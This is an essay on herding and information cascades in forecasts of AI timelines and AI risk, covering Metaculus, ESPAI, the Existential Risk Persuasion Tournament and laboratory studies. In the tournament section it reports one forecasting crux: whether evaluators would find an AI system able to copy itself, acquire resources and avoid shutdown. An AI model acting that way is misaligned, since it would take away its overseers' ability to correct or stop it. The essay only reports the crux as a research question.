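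The argument for showing the forecast is that people can learn from it. A newcomer who sees the crowd's date can start there and adjust for what she knows that others don't, which should usually work better than starting from nothing. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* makes a similar case for sharing reasons in the comments, where forecasters can learn from one another and refine their estimates.

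On short-term questions, the full Metaculus crowd usually beats a small group of its most accomplished forecasters, according to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. If the rest of the crowd were only copying, adding their forecasts would be unlikely to help. Metaculus also used to publish a forecast that weighted people by their records. On questions that resolved in 2021, its average squared error was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary crowd forecast.

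The reasons people share about general AI are less impressive. In October 2025, the two factors with the most votes on the page for weakly general AI were a Chinese war over Taiwan (27 votes) and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna (22 votes), while reliable AI agents with published evaluations had one vote.

Metaculus could ask people for a forecast before showing them the crowd's, then let them revise it, and store both answers. Forecasters could still learn from others, and the stored answers would show how much of any shift came from people following the crowd's forecast. Laboratory experiments on the effect of seeing other people's answers often work this way.

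### Is the fall evidence for short timelines?

Sarma and colleagues think that it is. They note that timelines based on thresholds like Metaculus's have fallen from 50 years to five, even where the criteria include robotics, and they call the direction of the change robust. The argument has some force because Metaculus scores its forecasters, and many of them have records on other questions. If such people moved their date for weakly general AI from 2042 to 2026 in about a year, they had probably seen something important.

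The best reply, which also applies to ESPAI's shift, is that the forecasters had mainly seen a series of public language models. If you know the same results, you mostly learn from the fall in the forecast dates how other people interpreted them. Two of the four tests for weakly general AI are about language and a third is school mathematics, so a forecaster who watched these models improve had to revise that date a great deal, without necessarily changing their mind about HLMI.

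The tests can't fully explain the earlier dates, because the forecast for the first general AI system moved about 26 years earlier and that system has to control a robot. The crowd's interpretation of AI news should therefore be treated as some evidence, especially if the crowd has interpreted such news well in the past. However, a commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* observed that the site had done worse on AI than on other subjects, and suggested that forecasters might share a bias about AI. In that case, frequent updating would only take them further from the truth.

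You could also ask why anyone should follow Metaculus forecasters rather than another group. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptic points out that the median year for AGI moves past 2045 if you consult AI experts or superforecasters instead of people around the Effective Altruism Forum, and declines to herd towards any of these groups. LEAP's superforecasters do give 2047, about 16 years later than the current Metaculus date. But LEAP defines AGI differently, so much of that gap may come from the definition rather than the forecasters.

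The crowd's current date is still useful to someone who hasn't followed AI closely and wants an estimate for these particular criteria, but individual changes in the date are much less useful. A reader who followed every change in the date for the first general AI system from February 2025 to October 2026 would have moved their estimate three years later and then more than two and a half years earlier. They would have ended with almost the same probability that the system would arrive by the end of 2030 as they had at the start.

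## How herding has been measured in other fields

Metaculus users can see the crowd's forecast before they answer, but the site's published data don't show how much they copy it. Economists and psychologists have measured copying more directly in cases where they knew each person's private information or where the right answer later became known.

### How sensible people can all be wrong

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently showed how people can herd through sound reasoning, without being timid or lazy. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices, so their own choices no longer reveal what they know.

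Suppose people decide one after another whether a new technology works, and the prior chance that it does is 50%. Each person has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see the earlier yes-or-no choices but not the earlier test results. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own test.

The first person follows her test result. If the second person's result agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If his result disagrees, the two results cancel out and he follows his own. Anyone watching can therefore work out both results from the two choices.

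Suppose the first two both said yes. Each favourable test doubles the odds, so the third person starts from odds of 4 to 1 that the technology works. An unfavourable test would only halve them to 2 to 1, so she says yes whatever her test shows. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says yes, and so does everyone after him. If the first two had disagreed, their tests would have cancelled out and the third person would have started from even odds.

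The first two people are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9, in which case the process starts again with the next pair. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. The chance that a cascade has begun by the time ten people have chosen is 98%, and once it has begun, more people make no difference to the odds that the answer is right. If ten people reach the same answer independently, those odds are 1,024 to 1, but they are still only 4 to 1 if the ten are in a cascade that began with the first two.

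The one-in-five figure depends on what undecided people do. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed they toss a coin, which makes the second person's choice less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven. Either way, people in the cascade do better than they would alone, since a single test is wrong one time in three. But if they had shared their test results, a large group would almost never be wrong.

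A cascade is also easy to break, even after a long run of agreement. Suppose someone publishes one more unfavourable test, no more accurate than the private ones. The odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next person with an unfavourable private test is back at even odds and follows that test. So opinion across a whole field can change suddenly without strong new evidence, because the old opinion may have rested on very little.

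It also matters who goes first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, describes a case where the first person's test is slightly better than everyone else's. Everyone after her should then defer to her, even if their own tests disagree, so the whole group relies on a single test and is wrong about one time in three. The review notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the senior judges' influence. Banerjee shows that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Metaculus similarly hides the crowd's forecast on a new question.

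### What a published probability gives away

AI forecasters usually publish probabilities, which reveal much more than a yes or a no. Here is what happens in the same example if the first two tests are favourable and the next three are not:

| Person | Own test | Yes-or-no choice | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | favourable | yes | 67% |
| Second | favourable | yes | 80% |
| Third | unfavourable | yes | 67% |
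| Fourth | unfavourable | yes | 50% |
| Fifth | unfavourable | yes | 33% |

The five people seem to agree if you look only at their yes-or-no choices, but their probabilities show that the third person had bad news and that by the fifth person the group has correctly concluded that the technology probably doesn't work. A cascade can't form as long as even weak private evidence changes what people publish.

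People in Banerjee's model can choose any point on a line and still herd, because they are paid only for hitting the exact right point. If an earlier person may have found it, choosing a point slightly away from hers gains nothing. Forecasting sites give credit for near misses, so this reason to herd matters less for forecasters.

Rounding is a bigger problem. In one case in the 2021 review, people may report only 0%, 50% or 100%, and their penalty is the square of their error. If each person has a private test that is right 70% of the time, following it to 0% or 100% carries an expected penalty of 0.3, while reporting 50% always carries a penalty of 0.25. The first person therefore reports 50% whatever the test shows, and so does everyone else. If the tests are right only 51% of the time, everyone still reports 50% even with 49 evenly spaced options. Estimates of AI risk also tend to be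 round numbers, so they may never reflect weak evidence.

You also need to know what a forecaster had already seen. In the table, the first and third people both publish 67%, the first after a single favourable test and the third after an unfavourable test of her own. If you think the third person worked alone, you will mistake her unfavourable result for a favourable one.

### Cascades in the laboratory

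Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, reproduced the yes-or-no version with real people. The experimenters picked one of two urns at random. One contained two light balls for every dark one, and the other had the opposite mixture. Six participants took turns. Each looked privately at one ball drawn from the urn, put it back, and announced which urn they thought it was. Each was paid for a correct guess. In the basic design, cascades formed in 41 (73%) of the 56 rounds in which the early draws made one possible.

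This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because most guesses are also consistent with simpler explanations. When the first two guesses agree, the third person's ball will match them 60% of the time, and in those cases a person who ignores the others makes the same guess as one who reasons perfectly. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested which rule people were using. They found little support for rational updating, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

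Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated cascades from other herding by asking participants for more than a choice. Each participant's private signal was a number, and before seeing it they had to state how high it would need to be for them to choose one option over the other. Someone who would follow the crowd whatever the number is in a cascade, while someone who would depart from it given a low enough number is still using her own evidence, even if both make the same choice. You could ask AI forecasters a similar question, such as what benchmark result would make them move their forecast to a later date.

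Experience doesn't seem to prevent herding. The 2021 review describes an experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals. In other experiments it describes, separate groups of people could download songs and see which ones earlier members of their group had chosen. The groups' popularity rankings had little in common, so early choices must have had a large effect. Comparing separate groups in this way works even when there is no right answer. If forecasts on two separate copies of the same question diverged, influence among the forecasters within each copy would be the likely reason.

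### Seeing other people's estimates

Forecasting a date is more like estimating a quantity than picking an urn. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss border with Italy. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everybody's estimates. Students who saw other people's answers gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but their groups' combined estimates did not become correspondingly more accurate.

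Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people estimate 60, 80, 120 and 180, for an average of 110. In each round, everyone moves halfway towards that average. After three rounds the average is still 110, but the lowest estimate is about 104, so the whole range is above the true answer. An outside reader who treats the narrow range as a measure of uncertainty will be confident in a wrong answer.

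The four people have good reason to be pleased, though. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

In the example, the first round of listening reduces the left side from 2,200 to 625, entirely by reducing the variance. Each person who listens can expect to do better, even though the group's average hasn't improved and a reader has lost information about how much people disagreed.

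Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network, where everyone saw the answers of the same number of neighbours, a centralised network, where one person's answers were visible to everyone, or a control group, where no one saw anyone else's answers. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and tended to get worse in the centralised ones.

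The average improved because people with better estimates revised them less. In the same four-person example, if the two people closest to the true value of 100 (those who said 80 and 120) keep their estimates and the others move halfway to the average, the new average is 107.5, which is closer to the truth than before. In a centralised network, the result depends on who is at the centre. The average rises to 145 if the other three move halfway towards the person who said 180, and falls to 95 if they move halfway towards the person who said 80.

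Network shape can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no such improvement, because none of their students had a privileged position. Their experiment had only twelve groups and could have missed a moderate gain. Its result also surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which people who received statistics or arguments from a previous round gave more accurate answers than people who received no feedback.

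The effect of social influence also depends on the kind of question. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. Groups did better with an equal say for everyone when the first estimates followed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but they did better with some people having more influence than others when a few first estimates were enormous.

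An example shows how the second result can arise. Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 60, 80, 120 and 1,000. Their average is 315. If one randomly chosen person gets half the weight and the average gets the other half, the result is closer to the truth than the average in three cases out of four. It is much further away in the fourth, when the chosen person is the one who said 1,000. Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical measure counts how often concentrated influence helps, so it doesn't reflect how large the errors are when it fails. In this example, concentrating influence nearly doubles the average squared error.

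A few ESPAI respondents give enormous numbers of years when asked when AI will arrive, so the answers are very skewed. Some social influence would probably improve the mean by pulling in the most extreme answers. It would help the median much less, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are.

### Copying to look competent, and disagreeing to stand out

People in a cascade copy others because they want the right answer, but people may also copy to protect their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want to appear able. Able managers see evidence about the truth, so they tend to agree with one another, while the rest see only noise. An employer who sees two managers disagree has reason to doubt at least one of them, but may blame bad luck if both make the same mistake. The second manager is therefore safer copying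 the first, even if his own evidence points the other way.

Banerjee notes that this kind of copying can do harm with only two people, whereas his own model needs at least three. The copying also depends on an audience, and an anonymous ESPAI respondent has little reputation to protect compared with an AI researcher who gives a date in public.

Incentives can also push forecasts apart. Suppose ten forecasters all think AI will probably reach some milestone around 2040, and the closest guess wins a prize. If all ten say 2040, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them says 2036 instead, she wins whenever the milestone arrives before 2038, which could easily be a 40% chance. She therefore has a reason to give a date other than the one she thinks most likely. Paying each forecaster based only on her own accuracy doesn't create this problem.

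Both motives exist in finance, where analysts publish forecasts of company earnings under their own names. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) review reputational explanations alongside cascades in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*. Herding is difficult to measure in these forecasts because analysts read the same company reports, so their numbers will be similar even if nobody copies.

### A test that uses the outcome

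In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati test for herding by checking whether actual earnings fall above or below each forecast, rather than by measuring how closely the forecasts cluster.

Here F is an analyst's forecast, C is the consensus of earlier forecasts, and A is the actual earnings. An honest analyst uses everything they know, including the consensus, to forecast the figure that earnings are equally likely to exceed or fall short of. So A should be above F half the time, whether F is above or below C.

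Suppose the consensus is 100 and an analyst honestly believes 110. If she herds, she might publish 105. Earnings will then be above her forecast more than half the time. If she wants to stand out, she might publish 115, and earnings will be below her forecast more than half the time. The test averages the rate of overshooting on both sides of the consensus:

overshoot rate = ½ × [P(A < F when F > C) + P(A > F when F < C)]

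An honest group scores 50%, a herding group scores lower, and an exaggerating group scores higher. Averaging the two probabilities keeps general optimism from distorting the score. If every analyst is somewhat too optimistic, the first probability might be 60% and the second 40%, which still average 50%. An unexpected recession that lowers every company's earnings has much the same effect.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts scored above 50%, meaning that they exaggerated their differences from the consensus in the direction of their own information. Looking only at how the forecasts clustered would have suggested the opposite. But the test can't show why analysts overshoot, because an analyst who overrates her private information will do so even if she has no wish to stand out.

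Analysts may also behave differently when they give advice than when they forecast earnings. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when an analyst moved towards it, and they took this as a sign that investors recognise herding and discount it. The two findings are compatible, because recommendations allow only a few options and earnings forecasts allow many. Cascade theory predicts more copying when there are few options, though concern for reputation could produce the same difference.

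The same idea works for probabilities of yes-or-no events. Suppose some people forecast 60% for a set of events while the displayed crowd forecast was 50%. If the events happen 70% of the time, those forecasters had good reason to disagree with the crowd but didn't move far enough from it. If the events happen only 55% of the time, they moved too far. Metaculus could calculate this for its resolved AI questions, since it has the time of each forecast and the crowd forecast displayed then.

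### The speed of light

Scientists can herd even when measuring something with a definite value. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared published values of several constants with later, better ones and found that physicists had often understated their errors.

The speed of light is one of their cases. In 1926 Albert Michelson published a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, less than 4 km/s above the modern figure of about 299,792. Four later results, published between 1928 and 1941, all fell between about 299,768 and 299,778. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the evidence into a recommended value of 299,776, which was about 16 km/s too low, although he gave its error as 4 km/s. Around 1950, new methods raised the accepted value back to almost exactly today's figure.

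The four results were also closer together than expected from their stated errors. Four independent measurements with errors of about 10 km/s each would typically span about 20 km/s. These spanned only 10 km/s, which is suspicious but could easily be chance.

One explanation is that physicists look hardest for mistakes when a result surprises them. Someone who gets 299,792 when everyone expects 299,775 checks the apparatus, finds a plausible correction and gets a lower number, while someone who gets 299,775 publishes it. This can pull results together even if everyone is honest. But three of the four experiments used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop up the light, so they may have agreed because they shared a fault. To avoid checking only surprising results, many physicists now hide the final number from themselves until they have finished checking the analysis. An AI forecaster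 who works out a surprisingly early date and then rechecks only the assumptions that made it early is making the same mistake.

### When many people consult one adviser

In the basic cascade model, each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, changes this by letting some people consult the same AI system, which gives them all the same advice. The others still have private tests. Everyone sees earlier choices, but nobody can tell who used the AI.

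A shared adviser makes people more likely to agree, which can start a cascade on very little evidence. But sensible observers know that some of the agreement may come from the same advice, so they discount it and rely on their own tests for longer.

Which effect is stronger depends on how reliable the AI's advice is. If the AI is less reliable than a private test, its users soon ignore it and follow the crowd, so nobody else ever learns what it advised. Wang finds that wrong cascades then become more common than in the original model if more than half of the people use the AI. If the AI is much more reliable, a user whose advice contradicts the crowd eventually follows the advice instead. Everyone then infers what the AI advised and follows it too, so the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI is.

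If each private test is right two times in three, that second result applies once the AI is right more than 80% of the time, which is how reliable two agreeing tests are. Between the two cases, a more accurate AI can make the group do worse. In one of Wang's examples, small improvements that push the AI's accuracy past certain thresholds raise the chance of a wrong cascade by about three or four percentage points, because they change how many later choices are needed to start one.

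The model is still theoretical, and it assumes yes-or-no choices and identical advice for every user. In practice, people who use the same language model may ask it different questions and get different answers. But the mathematics doesn't require the shared adviser to be an AI. The adviser could be a widely read report on AI timelines, and survey readers would have the same trouble telling how many respondents had relied on it.

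### What the AI surveys could supply

Each method needs records that most surveys of AI timelines don't keep or can't yet have:

| Method | What it needs | What the AI surveys have |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a cascade | The order of answers, what each person had seen, and a forecast made in private first | Metaculus has the order and the displayed forecast, but not a private forecast from each person |
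| Testing the effect of feedback | Random assignment to see or not see other people's answers | LEAP shows some outside forecasts and could withhold them at random |
| Measuring overshooting | Timestamps, the consensus at the time, and known outcomes | Metaculus has these for resolved questions, and LEAP could assemble them for its short-term ones |
| Comparing scatter with stated error | Each person's own uncertainty about the same quantity | ESPAI and Metaculus collect this |

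HLMI forecasts cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The best substitute is to test the same forecasters for herding on AI questions that have resolved, and to assume that people who copy others when forecasting next year's benchmarks also do so when forecasting the 2040s. They may copy more on the distant questions, where they have less evidence of their own and no score to worry about.

Only the last method in the table works for ESPAI, and its results point away from herding. The four measurements of the speed of light were closer together than expected from their errors, but ESPAI respondents disagree so widely that strong pressure to conform is unlikely.

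But a group can move together without becoming more alike. Suppose every respondent reads the same alarming article and doubles their odds. Someone at 4% goes to 8%, and someone at 75% goes to 86%. The ratio between their odds is unchanged, and no measure of spread in a single wave would show that the article had moved them both.

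## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its later score

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants recorded private forecasts before seeing anyone else's, so the tournament is a rare case where the same people estimated AI risk before and after encountering opposing views.

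### Stages, rewards and final estimates

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Everyone first forecast alone. The institute then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, which talked and forecast again. Next, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate and another forecast. Teams also exchanged arguments with each other before the final forecasts.

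Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute rewarded other things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists three: accuracy on events that might come before a catastrophe, arguments that persuaded other participants, and good guesses about what other participants would forecast. Paying for such guesses is called reciprocal scoring. If you believe 0.4% and expect the other group to say 3%, you earn money by guessing 3% for them. This gives you a reason to find out what the other side thinks. If reciprocal scoring affects your own forecast at all, it should pull that forecast towards theirs.

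The final median estimates were still far apart:

| By 2100, because of AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. After months of discussion, the experts' odds on extinction from AI were about eight times those of the superforecasters. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gave figures of 6% and 1% for AI, but he had earlier given the same figures as the estimates for extinction from all causes.

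### Why didn't they converge?

One possible explanation for the gap is that forecasters had no real incentive to be accurate on questions that resolve in 2100. Even if the institute could pay out that year and penalized each person by the square of their error, someone who said 3% would lose 0.0009 if humanity survived, and someone who said 0.38% would lose 0.00001. Almost no prize would make that difference worth an evening's work. But carelessness should make answers noisy, and it doesn't by itself explain why one group's answers were eight times higher. Astral Codex Ten also points out that the groups gave similar answers about the long-term future where they had good data on the past, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

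With weak incentives, participants may also have been tempted to leave their old forecasts unchanged. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant who noticed fewer comments and messages as the months went on.

What participants wrote is consistent with each side distrusting the other's expertise. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he met only a small fraction of them. He also found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was another round of hype. If you doubt that someone knows more than you do, you have little reason to replace your estimate with theirs.

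Some forecasters deferred to people outside the tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline forecasts with the institute, quotes one team's view that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for longer, such as the Metaculus crowd and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known report on AI timelines. On another question, the team cited the AI Impacts survey and the recent fall in the Metaculus dates. So the tournament's timelines are not fully independent of the other forecasts that moved in 2022.

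The groups disagreed less about whether advanced AI would arrive. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 75% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI exists. AI experts gave 87%, although only five of them answered. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume AGI would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The experts' median was 3%, higher by another factor of 3, even though they weren't assuming AGI. Timelines therefore explain less than half of the gap between the groups.

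Different priors probably explain much of the rest. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every source of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people's beliefs about the various risks were correlated, perhaps because some people think the world is more fragile than others do. New facts about AI would do little to change that belief.

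Accepting the same argument wouldn't close the gap either. If an argument leads a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% to double their odds, they move to 0.76% and 5.8%, and the gap in percentage points nearly doubles. They would converge only if they shared evidence the other lacked, or if each treated the other's estimate as evidence.

### Eight more weeks of argument

Some critics thought the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this some support, since it found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. But the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

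The institute had already tested the criticism in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

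The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end both groups could state the other's best arguments well. Their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed like this:

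| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. However, three of the six cited a change outside the project, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had just signed a public statement about the danger. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

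Karger sees no evidence that the participants, who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours, would have agreed after 1,000. That seems right for these people, but the institute had chosen sceptics whose estimates were still low after the tournament, and concerned participants who could present their side well. Both groups were probably harder to persuade than most forecasters.

### What would change their minds

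The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers might change somebody's estimate of the risk. Most would resolve by 2030. The participants then forecast the 33 most promising cruxes. For each, they gave their probability that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this roughly a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. By the martingale property, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09% if no group finds this. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage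 points to 21.5.

Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems that had tried to gain power. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from AI's near-term economic effects or from many of the usual measures of its abilities. If these expectations were right, a run of impressive benchmark results should bring their timelines forward a good deal more than it raises their risk estimates.

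The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than a reader would expect from the headline numbers. Both were about 90% sure that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe damage within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe damage included extinction, halving the population, or making people very unhappy. But the sceptics' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

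Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing, but how much is unclear because the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes. When the institute kept the 2100 deadline and asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the medians were 1% and 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group starts from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

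### Is AI opinion mainly herding?

If people mostly copied the risk estimates they saw, months in mixed teams should have brought the estimates of 0.38% and 3% much closer together. In laboratory studies, people soon move towards each other's guesses about quantities such as the length of a border. Extinction estimates seem to be different, perhaps because people arrive with views they have already defended.

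Herding within each group is harder to rule out. Many of the experts may have come from circles where high estimates were normal, since 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Each group also talked among themselves in the first team discussions before meeting the other side. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests that new information has come out, but they say they can't exclude social pressure.

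The estimates within each group varied too much for strict conformity. At the start, the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 4% to 65% and the sceptics' from one in a billion to 3%, although the sceptics' lowest figure may be a typing error that one of them later corrected.

The two groups had also seen the same year of AI news as everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% at the end of May 2023. So people could see the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 without greatly raising their risk estimates. How they responded depended on what they already believed, and perhaps on whom they listened to.

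### Who was right about the near future?

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a count that apparently treats each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

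| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual results two to four times as much probability as the other group did. This is surprising because the original tournament report had found little or no difference between the groups on the first three benchmarks. The groups may have had similar central forecasts while the experts gave more probability to a big jump.

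The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would be the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. They aren't, because better language models produced all four, so it is safer to count them as roughly one surprise, with a factor of perhaps 2.5.

The experts' greater willingness to expect change made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than there was, and again the experts were further off. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups scored almost the same.

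Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

### Accuracy and risk estimates

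The institute had hoped the short-term scores would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It split the participants into four groups by accuracy and found that the most accurate people were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and each long-term risk estimate were all close to zero.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which makes real correlations look smaller. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still have an ordinary score.

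In this tournament, forecasters with better records did not tend to give lower risk estimates. This counts against the common practice of giving weight to superforecasters' low estimates because of their records on other questions.

### Forecasts for 2025

A later group did better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the coming year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

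| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

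The first column includes the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time of the survey. Before o3, the FrontierMath record was 2%, so people who answered later had an easier task.

These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, but that doesn't show that forecasters in general had learned from their mistakes, because the people were different and were forecasting one year ahead instead of up to three. AI Digest found them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. People who already expected fast progress were likely to do well in a year when progress was fast.

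Even these forecasters were far too low on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, as the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the true figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly half of the shortfall. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

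People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away, if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Accurate benchmark forecasts over one year therefore can't show which timeline is right.

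LEAP's few results so far suggest that its experts still underestimate how quickly AI will improve on benchmarks. On both LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's measure of software tasks, AI reached or came close to the median expert's forecast well ahead of time. But forecasters disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, while the median expert forecast 33%.

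### From benchmarks to the 2040s

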